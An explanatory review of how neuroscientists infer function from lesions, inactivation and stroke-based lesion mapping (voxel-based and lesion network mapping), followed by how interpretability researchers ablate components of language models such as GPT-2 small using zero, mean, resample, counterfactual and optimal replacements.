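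Surgery usually stops finches from singing for a day or two, so researchers would not hear any early disturbance. To detect it, the team implanted electrodes in 11 birds and destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. The main results come from the four birds in which the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif.

HVC's background activity dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, and even when a song resembled the original, HVC's activity during it was very different. The song was reliably normal by the second day. By the third, HVC's activity differed from the original pattern no more than such recordings normally drift. Birds that lost more of Nif showed larger changes in HVC (the correlations were about −0.9), so the current itself probably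 did not cause the disruption.

These four birds sang while they recovered, so they had practice. The claim that recovery needs no practice rests on the finches with lesions on both sides, which had not sung since surgery, and on the rats, which had no access to the task. The recordings also give it some support, because HVC's activity pattern recovered mostly overnight, when the birds were silent.

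### Homeostatic recovery and diaschisis

Many neurons adjust their own excitability to keep their activity near a set level, which neuroscientists call homeostatic regulation. Otchy and colleagues proposed that HVC recovers this way. They modelled HVC as a chain of 80 groups of 15 neurons, in which each group excites the next and Nif supplies extra excitation throughout.

As a simplified example, suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units, and it normally receives 7 from the previous group and 4 from Nif. Without Nif it receives only 7, so it stays silent and the chain stops there. If inactivity gradually makes the neuron more excitable, its threshold falls, and once the threshold reaches 7 the chain runs to the end again. The connections between one group and the next set the order of the song, so the order does not depend on Nif.

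In the full model, removing Nif made the chain run more slowly and often stop early. The birds also sang more slowly after the lesion and broke off more of their songs, and both changes faded over the following days. The model recovered equally well whether the neurons lowered their thresholds, raised their electrical resistance or strengthened their synapses, so the experiment does not show which of these mechanisms real neurons use, and the team did not rule out others.

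*Diaschisis* is the temporary effect of local brain damage on distant parts of the brain. Stroke patients often regain some abilities within days or weeks, and part of this recovery happens without rehabilitation. Homeostatic recovery of undamaged areas could explain some of the improvement, though Otchy and colleagues did not study patients.

### Instructive and permissive roles

Otchy and colleagues use their results to distinguish *instructive* from *permissive* areas. An area is instructive for a behaviour if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs and cannot get elsewhere. It is permissive if suddenly silencing it makes the behaviour fail, even though it supplies no such information. On this account, Nif is permissive for adult song and the motor cortex is permissive for the lever skill. Both may be instructive for learning, since young finches need Nif to copy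 a song and rats need the motor cortex to acquire the skill.

Inactivation alone cannot separate these roles. A week before Otchy and colleagues published, *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015) reported that cortical activity was both necessary and sufficient for a learned skill in mice, reaching for and grasping a food pellet. The evidence for sufficiency was that when the experimenters stopped inhibiting the cortex, its activity rebounded and trained, hungry mice made a normal grasping movement even with no pellet there. But the rebound might have triggered a movement stored elsewhere, and the loss of the skill during inhibition might have been an off-target effect.

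Both laboratories may be right about their own tasks. Kawai and colleagues designed the lever task to require no dexterity. Lopes and colleagues note that rats with motor-cortex lesions have lasting trouble grasping with their paws, so the cortex could well be instructive for picking up a pellet.

Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, looked for what does instruct such a skill by silencing two inputs to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. Silencing the input from the motor cortex prevented learning but had no effect on a skill that rats had already learned. Silencing the input from the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, destroyed the learned skill, and the rats could not relearn it. This is strong evidence that the thalamic input instructs the skill, because no other circuit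 made up for its loss.

### Recovery or takeover

An animal may recover from a lesion because the missing area was only permissive, or because another circuit has taken over its function. Slonina and colleagues consider such takeovers likely, given how much brains and behaviour can change. If they are right, lesions make some instructive areas look dispensable.

Experimenters can check whether recovery depends on practice. Mice with damage to the barrel cortex, which receives touch signals from the whiskers, regained the ability to do a whisker task in about two days. The recovery depended on experience with the task, which looks more like relearning than homeostasis.

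Researchers can also remove more tissue. When Sherrington's team removed neighbouring cortex from animals that had recovered from losing the whole arm area, the arm got no worse. Lopes and colleagues contrast this with a later study by Glees and Cole, who removed smaller patches of motor cortex. In those monkeys, electrical stimulation of the cortex around the lesion moved the affected fingers, and removing that cortex brought the weakness back, so it had apparently taken over from the lost tissue. Similarly, monkeys recover their eye movements after losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but not after losing both.

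Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, a preprint with a version from September 2025, used optogenetics to create a reversible version of a lesion. They trained mice to lick when a faint striped patch appeared on a screen. In seven mice they removed the primary visual cortex from one side. The mice became much worse at detecting the patch, then largely recovered within ten days, though not completely. In 13 other mice, the team silenced the same area in three stages:

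1. For six days, the light was on during a third of the trials. The mice did much worse on those trials.
2. For another six days, the light stayed on for the whole session, which lasted about an hour. Detection recovered.
3. The light went back to a third of the trials. The deficit returned on the first day.

Quintana and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex normally instructs this behaviour and that mice switch to another circuit only when the visual cortex stays silent. If it had been only permissive, downstream areas should have adjusted to its absence during the second stage, and brief silencing should then have done little harm. Those adjustments might have reversed overnight, when the visual cortex was working normally, but then the mice should have started each session of the second stage badly, and they did not. If the mice had withstood brief silencing, the result would have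 been harder to interpret, since they might have permanently relearned the task with another circuit.

There are two reasons for caution. Continuous light reduced neural activity by 76% in the three mice in which the team recorded it, so the mice may have learned to use the remaining activity. The preprint also gives conflicting statistics for the speed of recovery. According to its text, the mice did about as well on the first full day of continuous silencing as they had without silencing, but a figure caption lists a significant difference. Both indicate that the mice had recovered by the last day of that stage.

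The distinction also leaves out a third possibility, that the damaged area itself reorganises. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently muted some of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of zebra finches. The birds' song began to degrade within 2 to 5 days and was unrecognisable by day 10. By about day 70 it had returned to its original form, although HVC neurons still fired less at night than those of control birds. So the return of a behaviour does not prove that the circuit has returned to its old state. The birds also recovered far more slowly than a language model, which can offset the loss of a part within a single computation.

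### How much results vary: the auditory cortex

Slonina and colleagues grade the deficits that experimenters have found after disabling the auditory cortex. The rows below combine studies that targeted only the primary auditory area with studies that also affected neighbouring areas.

| Task | Primates, lesion | Carnivores, lesion | Rodents, lesion | Rodents, inactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a sound | moderate, partly recovers | mild | none | mild to severe |
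| Telling frequencies apart | moderate, partly recovers | moderate, partly recovers | none to mild | mild to severe |
| Telling natural sounds apart | severe | severe | moderate | mild to moderate |
| Locating a sound | severe | severe | none | not listed |

For the two simplest tasks, inactivation impairs rodents more than lesions do, as in Otchy's rats. Off-target effects could explain this. Slonina and colleagues suggest another possibility, that a partly silenced area still sends signals that resemble normal activity but carry no information about the sound, and that downstream areas go on using them. A lesion would eliminate these signals. This might also explain a result that Quintana and colleagues cite, in which mice regained the ability to tell pure tones apart within hours of an auditory-cortex lesion but not during equally long optogenetic silencing. Homeostasis alone does not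 easily explain the difference, because downstream areas lose input in both cases.

For natural sounds, however, inactivating tissue with light caused somewhat milder deficits in rodents than lesions did, perhaps because the light silenced too little tissue. The severity of a deficit also depends on how experimenters apply a drug. Rats had mild trouble telling frequencies apart after muscimol injections at four sites, but severe trouble when muscimol covered the surface of the cortex.

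The species differences in locating sounds may arise because animals compare different cues between their ears. Carnivores and primates can compare both the timing and the loudness of a sound at each ear, and they may need the cortex to combine these cues. Rats and mice rely on loudness differences, which makes the task simpler. But nobody has formally compared the species, and the studies also differ in method and in the brain area they disabled.

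Small changes to a task can also make a deficit appear or disappear. Animals with auditory-cortex lesions have severe difficulty telling a rising tone from a falling one when both cover the same range of frequencies. If the ranges overlap only partly, the deficit is mild, because the animal can listen for a frequency that occurs in only one of the tones. Rewards given during inactivation can also affect the result. If an animal receives its usual rewards, it can learn another way to solve the task. If the experimenter withholds them or gives them at random, an animal that can feel the cold or see the light may change its behaviour on those trials, and the experimenter may mistake this for a deficit.

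## Inferring function from accidental brain damage in people

Neurologists who study people with brain damage reason as they would in an ablation experiment, inferring what a region does from what changes when it is damaged. But because illness or injury made the lesion, they can't choose its place, the method or the day of the test, as an experimenter who silences a rat's auditory cortex can. There is no alternative for most of the human brain, since magnetic stimulation reaches only cortex near the skull.

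Strokes cause many of the lesions that researchers study. In the most common kind, a blocked artery cuts off blood to tissue, so the damage follows the artery's territory rather than the borders between functional areas. Bell and Bultitude point out that strokes involve the middle cerebral artery more often than the posterior one, so the back of the brain is underrepresented in lesion studies. Strokes rarely damage areas supplied by more than one artery. Some patients became famous because their damage was so unusual. One, known as TN, lost nearly all of the occipital cortex on both sides in two successive strokes.

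Researchers rarely have test scores from before the injury, so they usually have to compare patients with other people. Stroke patients tend to be old and often have other illnesses. Surgical patients such as H.M. have often had years of seizures, which can themselves damage the brain. In the first days after the injury, patients may be drowsy or have other injuries, and they would rather see their families than take tests. Most testing therefore happens weeks or years later, by which time the brain may have reorganised.

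### Comparing patients voxel by voxel

With enough patients, some of these differences average out. Elizabeth Bates and her colleagues introduced the standard way of combining cases, voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, in 2003. A voxel is a small cube of the scanned brain, often 2 mm across. The analysis has five steps:

1. Outline the lesion on each patient's scan, so that every voxel counts as damaged or intact.
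2. Stretch all the scans to fit one template, so that a given voxel refers to the same place in every brain.
3. At each voxel, compare the test scores of patients with damage there and patients without it.
4. Correct for the number of comparisons.
5. Correct for the size of the lesions.

The fourth step matters because a brain contains so many voxels. If researchers tested 90,000 of them at the usual 5% level, about 4,500 would appear significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests.

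The fifth step accounts for lesion size. Large strokes damage more voxels and cause more deficits of every kind, so a voxel that only large strokes reach will seem to matter for everything. Researchers often add total lesion volume to the statistics to correct for this. But lesions that reach the cortex tend to be larger than those confined to the tissue beneath it, so the correction can hide real effects in the cortex.

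*Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (2026) reports that lenient corrections make the map more likely to include the critical area but also mark many voxels unrelated to the deficit. Anyone who uses them should be cautious about drawing causal conclusions.

### How arteries displace the result

Suppose one branch of an artery supplies two voxels, and naming pictures depends on voxel A but not on voxel B. Ten patients have a stroke in that branch, lose both voxels, and name 40% of the pictures. Ten others have strokes elsewhere and name 90%. Comparing patients with and without damage at each voxel gives a 50-point difference for both, so B wrongly appears necessary for naming. A patient who had lost only B and could still name pictures normally would reveal the mistake, but a stroke in this branch always destroys both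 voxels.

The irrelevant voxel can even have a lower p-value than the voxels that cause the deficit when damaged. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if damage to the voxel were unrelated to the deficit. Suppose naming depends on voxels A1 and A2, failing if either is lost, but not on voxel B. Five patients lose A1 and B, five lose A2 and B, and ten lose none of the three. The first ten cannot name pictures and the last ten can, so the deficit is more strongly associated with damage to B than with damage to A1 or A2.

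| Voxel | Impaired, with damage there | Impaired, without damage there | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 15 | 0.03 |
| A2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 15 | 0.03 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.00001 |

Correcting for just these three comparisons lowers the significance threshold to 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017, so only B remains significant. B would still rank first in a study of 200 patients with the same pattern of strokes.

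Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how far the damage patterns of real strokes displace the inferred location of a function. Nobody knows for certain the true locations behind real deficits, so they used real lesions and simulated deficits. They collected scans from 581 stroke patients in London and mirrored the lesions onto one hemisphere. Then they picked a voxel, assumed that some function depended on it alone, and labelled every patient whose lesion included it as impaired. They ran the standard analysis on these labels and measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the area the analysis identified. They repeated this for all 90,469 voxels that at least four lesions included.

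The average error was 15.7 mm, enough to move a function into a different lobe, or from the cortex into the white matter. The direction of the errors, which followed the arteries, is better evidence of bias, because random scatter would also produce an average distance above zero. Sites in the cortex shifted inward to the deep white matter, and sites in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes shifted toward the middle cerebral artery and its branches. In these models the marked area always contained the true voxel, so the error was in where the area was centred.

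Few functions depend on a single voxel, so the team repeated the exercise with Brodmann areas, the numbered regions of a standard map of the cortex. Damage to at least 20% of an area caused the deficit nine times out of ten. The average error was 15.9 mm, and it varied much more from place to place. Using the most significant voxel instead of the centre reduced the error only slightly, to 15.2 mm.

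Mah and colleagues also applied the method to a dispute about visuospatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of the space around them. Some researchers had traced neglect to two areas, one in the parietal lobe and one in the frontal lobe, while another group had traced it to the superior temporal gyrus. When the team simulated a deficit that followed damage to either the parietal or the frontal area, the standard analysis placed it mostly outside both, in the superior temporal gyrus. The temporal result could therefore be an artefact, though the simulation doesn't settle what neglect depends on.

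Mah and colleagues argue that the errors would only be larger with real deficits, because imperfect behavioural data add an error of their own. That is likely on average, but at a particular site the two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

### Analysing all the voxels together

The standard method is univariate, so it tests each voxel separately. A multivariate method analyzes the whole pattern of damage. Mah and colleagues used a support vector machine, a program that learns to sort cases into two groups by giving each voxel a weight. They trained it on 556 patients, tested it on the other 25, and repeated this with 17 random selections. In the neglect simulation, it correctly identified about 80% of the impaired patients and 97% of the unimpaired ones, and its largest weights were in the two true areas. In a similar simulation of picture naming, the displacement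 became much smaller but did not disappear.

Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, argued that anyone who draws conclusions from strokes needs such methods, even to find a single critical area, because the difficulty comes from the shape of the lesions. He was replying to some neurologists who saw the methods as an optional extra for people who study networks of areas. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, separate this problem from the milder one of ignoring that several areas work together, which gives a coarse but still broadly right picture of the brain.

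No statistical method can make up for patterns of damage that no patient has. In the invented example, "damage to B" and "damage to A1 or A2" pick out the same ten people, so a classifier has no basis for preferring the correct answer. Multivariate methods also need hundreds or thousands of patients, far more than most studies have. There is no agreed way to decide which weights are significant, and Mah and colleagues simply displayed as many voxels as the univariate analysis had marked. They had also shown success for only two pairs of areas, and the method might fail for a function that depends on five or six.

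A deficit is also hard to map when damage to any one of several sites can cause it. Suppose there are two such sites, far apart, and a study has ten patients with damage at each, plus twenty unimpaired patients with strokes elsewhere. All ten patients with damage at the first site are impaired, but so are ten of the thirty without it. Those ten make the first site look less important, and in a smaller sample the analysis could miss it. *How distributed processing produces false negatives in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses* (2018) recovered such missed areas by running the analysis repeatedly. It concludes that even multivariate statistics will not be enough without a model of how the damaged areas work together.

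### Lesion network mapping

Neurologists had long known that damage to different parts of the brain can cause the same symptom. According to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023), lesions outside the hippocampus can cause amnesia, and lesions outside the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, can cause involuntary jerking on one side of the body. In 2015 the neurologist Aaron Boes and his colleagues proposed that the damaged sites might be connected to the same brain regions. Their method, lesion network mapping, uses a database of healthy brains to identify those connections.

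The database usually holds scans of about 1,000 healthy people lying at rest. Two regions count as functionally connected if their activity rises and falls together. Researchers place a patient's lesion on the standard brain, take the average activity of the voxels it covers in each healthy person, and correlate it with the activity of every other voxel. Averaging these correlations over the database gives one map of connections for each lesion, without measuring the patient's own connections. The researchers then look for regions that appear in most of the maps, for example in at least 75%.

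Some of the settings in lesion network mapping were arbitrary. Cohen and Fox (2020), in *Reply*, accepted that researchers were free to choose the size of the database and the threshold for calling two regions connected. In January 2026, Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues made a more serious criticism in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, arguing that the method gives much the same map for almost any symptom.

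Their argument is mathematical. Arrange the database as a table with one row and one column for each brain region, in which each entry gives the strength of the connection between two regions. Looking up a lesion's connections means reading one row (or averaging a few), and combining patients means adding the rows together:

*network map = sum of the table's rows for all the lesions*

The patients determine only which rows go into the sum. With more scattered lesions, the sum approaches the total of all the rows. This total gives each region's overall connection strength, or degree, and is the same for every symptom.

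In a hypothetical network of five regions, a hub, H, has a connection of 0.6 with each of P, Q, R and S, which have connections of only 0.1 with one another. One symptom follows lesions in P and Q, and another follows lesions in R and S. Excluding the lesion sites, the average map for the first symptom shows 0.6 at H and 0.1 at R and S, and the map for the second shows 0.6 at H and 0.1 at P and Q. Both maps implicate H, although the symptoms share no lesion site and no patient has damage to H.

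### The critics' tests and the replies

Van den Heuvel and colleagues tested the prediction in several ways, using correlations between maps (1 means the same pattern, 0 means no relation):

- *Random lesions.* They took published lesions that had disrupted patients' sense of controlling their own actions and moved them to random places 1,000 times. The median correlation with the original map was 0.84.
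- *Scrambled connections.* They shuffled the database's connections but kept each region's degree. For four conditions, the new maps correlated with the old ones at between 0.66 and 0.94.
- *Published maps.* Of 102 maps from earlier studies, 78 significantly resembled the map of degree. Some regions, such as the insula, appeared in up to 74% of them.
- *General properties.* Nine general features of the database, including degree and the main groupings of regions, accounted for 93% of the variation in the maps they could reconstruct.

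These results are strong evidence that the raw maps heavily reflect the database, but weaker evidence that the maps contain nothing else. The average correlation between published maps was 0.40, and two maps that correlate at 0.40 share only 16% of their variance. The 93% figure also allows for differences between symptoms, because their maps may combine the nine features in different proportions.

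The method's developers replied that they already knew of the problem and controlled for it. Boes told The Transmitter that his group uses comparison patients whose maps share the same nonspecific pattern (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*). Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard reanalysed their own data and found that the maps differed between conditions. Siddiqi objects that the critics left out this specificity testing (Askham, 2026, *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Fox concedes that his group had never published a clear guide to the full procedure.

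A specificity test compares one symptom's lesions with lesions that cause other symptoms. For instance, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) used 716 control lesions from 22 syndromes. In the five-region example, subtracting the second symptom's map from the first would cancel H, as the defenders want, but it would also do so if H really contributed to both symptoms.

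Van den Heuvel and colleagues think the test is too easy to pass. A large mixture of control lesions approximates the map of degree, so any group of lesions that cluster even slightly will differ from it. In their simulations, 64% of lesion sets with slight overlap produced significant regions, as did 97% of sets with somewhat more overlap. Strokes overlap because they follow the same arteries, whatever the symptom, so a significant result need not reflect the symptom.

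A stricter test compares the real map with maps from randomly placed lesions. When van den Heuvel and colleagues did this, 70 of 78 maps did not differ significantly from chance. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results with their own version of the test, described in a May preprint, *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' size, shape and overlap, and kept only regions that appeared more often in the real map than chance would predict.

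Cui and colleagues linked lesions that cause visual deficits to the visual cortex, those that cause amnesia to the hippocampus and cingulate cortex, and those that cause stuttering to the putamen, a structure involved in movement. They found no significant region for migraine, for 100 artificial lesions, or for 100 lesions drawn from a mixture of conditions. The migraine set had only 11 sites, so the test may have missed a real effect. The random lesions could fall anywhere in the brain, whereas real strokes follow the arteries, so a shared artery could still produce a false result. The lack of a significant result for the mixed lesions is somewhat reassuring on this point, although mixing conditions may also have diluted any effect of the arteries.

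Prediction provides a separate check. If a map captures what a symptom depends on, the connections of a new patient's lesion should help to predict that patient's deficits. In a comparison on a large group of stroke patients, functional connections looked up in a database of healthy people predicted deficits poorly. Alexander Cohen and his colleagues objected that lesion network mapping does predict deficits, and Salvalaggio, De Filippo De Grazia and colleagues (2021) defended the comparison in *Reply*. Pini, Salvalaggio and colleagues (2021) improved accuracy with a revised version of the method in *A novel stroke lesion network mapping approach*, but prediction remained poor.

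The dispute matters in practice because at least seven clinical trials rely on these maps, and some use them to choose where to stimulate patients' brains. Fox regards benefit to patients as the most important test. A successful trial would show that a target is useful for treatment, but not that it is specific to one disorder, unless researchers also tested it in patients with other disorders.

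## What to put in place of a removed part of a neural network

A researcher who ablates part of a trained network can choose the part exactly, unlike a neurologist studying stroke damage, but must also decide what the rest of the network receives in its place. For example, each attention head in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream at each position in the text. Leaving a head out of the sum is the same as adding 768 zeros, and later components multiply the resulting stream by weights that training adjusted while the head was contributing. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation substitutes some value for that output.

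### The replacement methods

In the table, *A(x)* is the component's output on the input *x*, and *x′* is another input from the same task.

| Method | What replaces *A(x)* | Data needed | Reasonable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | none | zero is a normal or neutral output for the component |
| Mean | the average of *A(x′)* over many inputs | a sample of task inputs | later components respond roughly linearly to the output |
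| Resample | *A(x′)* for one randomly drawn input | a sample of task inputs with similar layouts | the component should take a value that it really produces |
| Counterfactual | *A(π(x))*, where *π(x)* is a matched input that lacks the information under study | a matched partner for every input | the question is about one specific piece of information |
| Optimal | *c*, the constant that gives the lowest average loss | a sample of task inputs, and training to find *c* | the question is how well the network could do without the component's information |
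| Added noise | *A(x) + ε*, where *ε* is random | an estimate of how much the output normally varies | partial damage is enough |

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation and added noise are *partial*, because the replacement still depends on the input and may carry information about it.

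In 2022, Meng and colleagues used noise to study how the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They added noise to the token vectors of the subject's name, with three times the standard deviation that token vectors normally have. When Li and Janson repeated this, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3%. When they instead replaced the vectors with a trained constant, it fell to 8.7%. The noisy vectors had probably kept some information about the subject.

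The formulas leave several practical choices open. A component in a language model produces one output per position, so Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position, using 20,000 prompts. But prompts differ in length, and if only one reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, which retains the information that the ablation should remove. They therefore pooled the later positions. For zero and optimal ablation, they did not ablate the first position, because it holds a padding token that is the same in every prompt, and attention heads often attend to it when no other token gives a strong signal.

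With resampling, the result depends partly on which replacement is drawn. To compare two versions of a network fairly, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one replacement for each head and uses it in both versions.

### A component that outputs 9 or 11

Suppose a component outputs 9 or 11 with equal chance, and the rest of the network subtracts 10, so the intact network outputs −1 or 1. An experimenter replaces the component's output and records the mean squared change in the network's output.

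- *Zero ablation.* The network always outputs −10. The change is −9 when the component would have output 9, and −11 when it would have output 11. The mean squared change is (81 + 121) / 2 = 101.
- *Resampling.* Half the time the draw matches the original value and nothing changes. Otherwise the output changes by 2, so the mean squared change is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2.
- *Mean ablation.* The network receives 10 and outputs 0, which is always 1 away from the intact output. The mean squared change is 1.
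- *Optimal ablation.* No constant does better than 10, so the result is also 1.

In a linear network like this one, mean ablation measures the variance of the component's output, resampling measures twice the variance, and zero ablation measures the variance plus the square of the mean. Here the square of the mean is 100, so nearly all of the effect of zero ablation comes from how far the outputs are from zero rather than from the difference between 9 and 11. Adding noise is even worse, because it changes the final output by exactly the amount of noise the experimenter chooses to add.

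Suppose instead that the network computes the absolute value of (output − 10). Its answer is 1 whether the component outputs 9 or 11, so the component carries no information that the network uses.

| Replacement | Output − 10 | Absolute value of (output − 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 81 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal | 1 (using 10) | 0 (using 9 or 11) |

Zero ablation makes this useless component look almost as important as before. Mean ablation also shows an effect, because the component never outputs its own average. Given 10, the network outputs 0, which the intact network never does. Li and Janson point out that the mean is the best constant if the network is linear in the component's output and the loss is a squared distance, but can be arbitrarily bad in a nonlinear network.

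### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a network. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later components would have used. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information. A spoofed network may process the input as if it were a different one, or it may receive a combination of signals that no training input produced, in which case its later activations may stop making sense.

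In the first toy network, deletion accounts for a change of 1, because even the best constant carries no information about whether the component would have output 9 or 11. Spoofing adds another 1 under resampling and 100 under zero ablation. In the second network there is nothing to delete, so the 81 and the 1 are entirely due to spoofing.

Spoofing can increase the loss far more than removing information does. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If it lost only that information, it should give each label a probability of 50%. Li and Janson measure loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they separate. The loss here would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the classifier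 gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite. The inserted value is normal for that component, so even a realistic replacement can mislead. Slonina and colleagues suggested that a partly silenced auditory cortex may mislead downstream areas in much the same way.

One way to limit spoofing is to train the network with dropout, which sets randomly chosen parts to zero during training so that later components learn to treat a zero as a sign that a part is off. Zero ablation is then a fair test of deletion. But Li and Janson note that retraining produces a different network from the one under study, and that dropout tends to make a network spread the same work over many components, which makes it harder to find out what any one of them does.

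### Why optimal ablation gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson define a component's importance by how well the network could have done on a task without it. They measure this with the *ablation loss gap*, the average KL divergence between the ablated network's predictions and those of the intact network. The intact network has a loss of zero by this measure, so the gap cannot be negative, and a larger gap means more damage.

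They prove that no total ablation can have a smaller gap than optimal ablation. Let *g(a)* be the average loss, over all task inputs, when the constant *a* replaces the component's output. The proof has three steps:

1. Any total ablation replaces the output with a value drawn independently of the input. The draw may be random, as in resampling, or always the same, as in zero ablation.
2. Because the draw is independent of the input, the gap for the whole method is the average of *g(a)* over the values that the method draws.
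3. An average cannot be smaller than the smallest possible value of *g(a)*, which is the gap for optimal ablation.

In the first toy network, *g(9)* = 2 and *g(11)* = 2, so resampling gives 2, while *g(10)* = 1. The proof requires the replacement to be independent of the input, because a replacement that depends on the input could be the component's original output, which would do no damage. The result therefore does not cover counterfactual ablation or added noise.

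Li and Janson infer that when another total method gives a larger gap than the optimal one, the difference is due to spoofing, because the best constant contains no more information about the input than the other method's replacement but harms performance less. The optimal gap may still include some spoofing, since every available constant may distort the network's later computation a little.

Finding the best constant takes work. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it step by step in whichever direction reduces the loss. For single units, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an approximate formula from the slope and curvature of the loss at the unit's normal outputs:

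*constant ≈ curvature-weighted mean of the unit's outputs − (sum of slopes / sum of curvatures)*

Inputs on which the loss changes sharply with the unit's value get more weight in this mean. The formula gives 10 for both toy networks. This is correct for the first, but it is the worst choice between 9 and 11 for the second, because the slope and curvature at 9 and 11 do not reflect the kink halfway between them. A step-by-step search that starts exactly at 10 could get stuck there too. The proof applies to the true optimum, but an experimenter has only the best constant the search found, so the measured gap may be somewhat too large.

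### Single components of GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must finish "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small in turn. They made the counterfactual prompts by replacing only the names, choosing the new ones at random. They also tried counterfactual mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over such prompts.

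| Method | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the other 88.9% was due to spoofing. Spoofing made up two thirds of the median component's gap even under mean ablation, which produced the smallest gap of the three usual total ablation methods.

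The rank correlations measure how closely two methods agree on which components matter most, with 1 meaning the same order. Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier measures of deletion, because a well-matched prompt changes little apart from the information under study. Optimal ablation had the highest correlation with the counterfactual ranking, at 0.907, and zero ablation had the lowest, at 0.590. A researcher who uses zero ablation to choose which heads to study will often choose different heads from one who uses counterfactual ablation.

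Optimal and counterfactual ablation, the two best-matched methods, still give gaps of different sizes. For the median component, the optimal gap was 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average counterfactual gap was more than eight times the average optimal gap. A minority of components must therefore have had far larger gaps under counterfactual ablation. One likely reason is that some heads copy names. With a counterfactual prompt, such a head adds support for a name that does not appear in the original sentence, so the ablation inserts misleading information (spoofing) instead of just deleting information.

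### Objections to optimal and counterfactual ablation

An optimised constant might help the network. If the experimenter measures accuracy, the ablated network can even outperform the intact one, for example because the intact network trades some accuracy on this task for better performance on others. Li and Janson avoid this by measuring how closely the ablated network's predictions match the intact network's, so no constant can score better than the intact network.

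That does not fully answer the objection, because the constant can still make up for part of what the component did. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every prompt of a task, and the network fails without it. The best constant is 10, so the optimal gap is zero and the component appears unimportant. Mean ablation also misses such a component if the experimenter averages over the task's own prompts. This is a problem if the experimenter wants to know what the network needs in order to produce an English name, but not if the question is where the network determines that the answer is "John".

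Fitting a constant also gives the experimenter many numbers to adjust. A head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each position before a fixed matrix expands them to 768, so fitting a separate constant for each of 15 positions means fitting 960 numbers. Testing on new prompts would show whether the constants overfit the prompts used to fit them, but not whether they supply something that all the prompts share. Li and Janson concede that a separate constant for every connection between components might increase the network's computing capacity, and in their work on whole circuits they allow only one constant per component.

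Counterfactual ablation requires researchers to design matched inputs. For sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", where the model should continue with a later year, they change 1889 to 1801, so that almost any ending is valid. This works because only one token changes. Adding "not" after "is" in "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later token along by one position, so the replacement puts the activation for "a" where the one for "city" belongs. Li and Janson expect the same problem with sentence order, misspelled words, and any broad ability, such as grammar, that depends on more than a few tokens.

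How partners are chosen can also change the result. In the first toy network, the mean squared change is 4 when partners always swap 9 and 11, and 2 when partners are drawn at random. Swapping inserts the wrong value every time, while random drawing only makes the value uninformative.

### When the choice matters

Some experiments give nearly the same result whichever replacement is used. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on the five heads that mattered most for maths word problems in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Replacing them with zeros lowered the score on those problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3%, a difference well within the variation between samples of questions. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points for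 removing the parts a prediction needed, but not for keeping only those parts and replacing everything else. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that the conclusions from zeroing whole sets of components also held under mean ablation.

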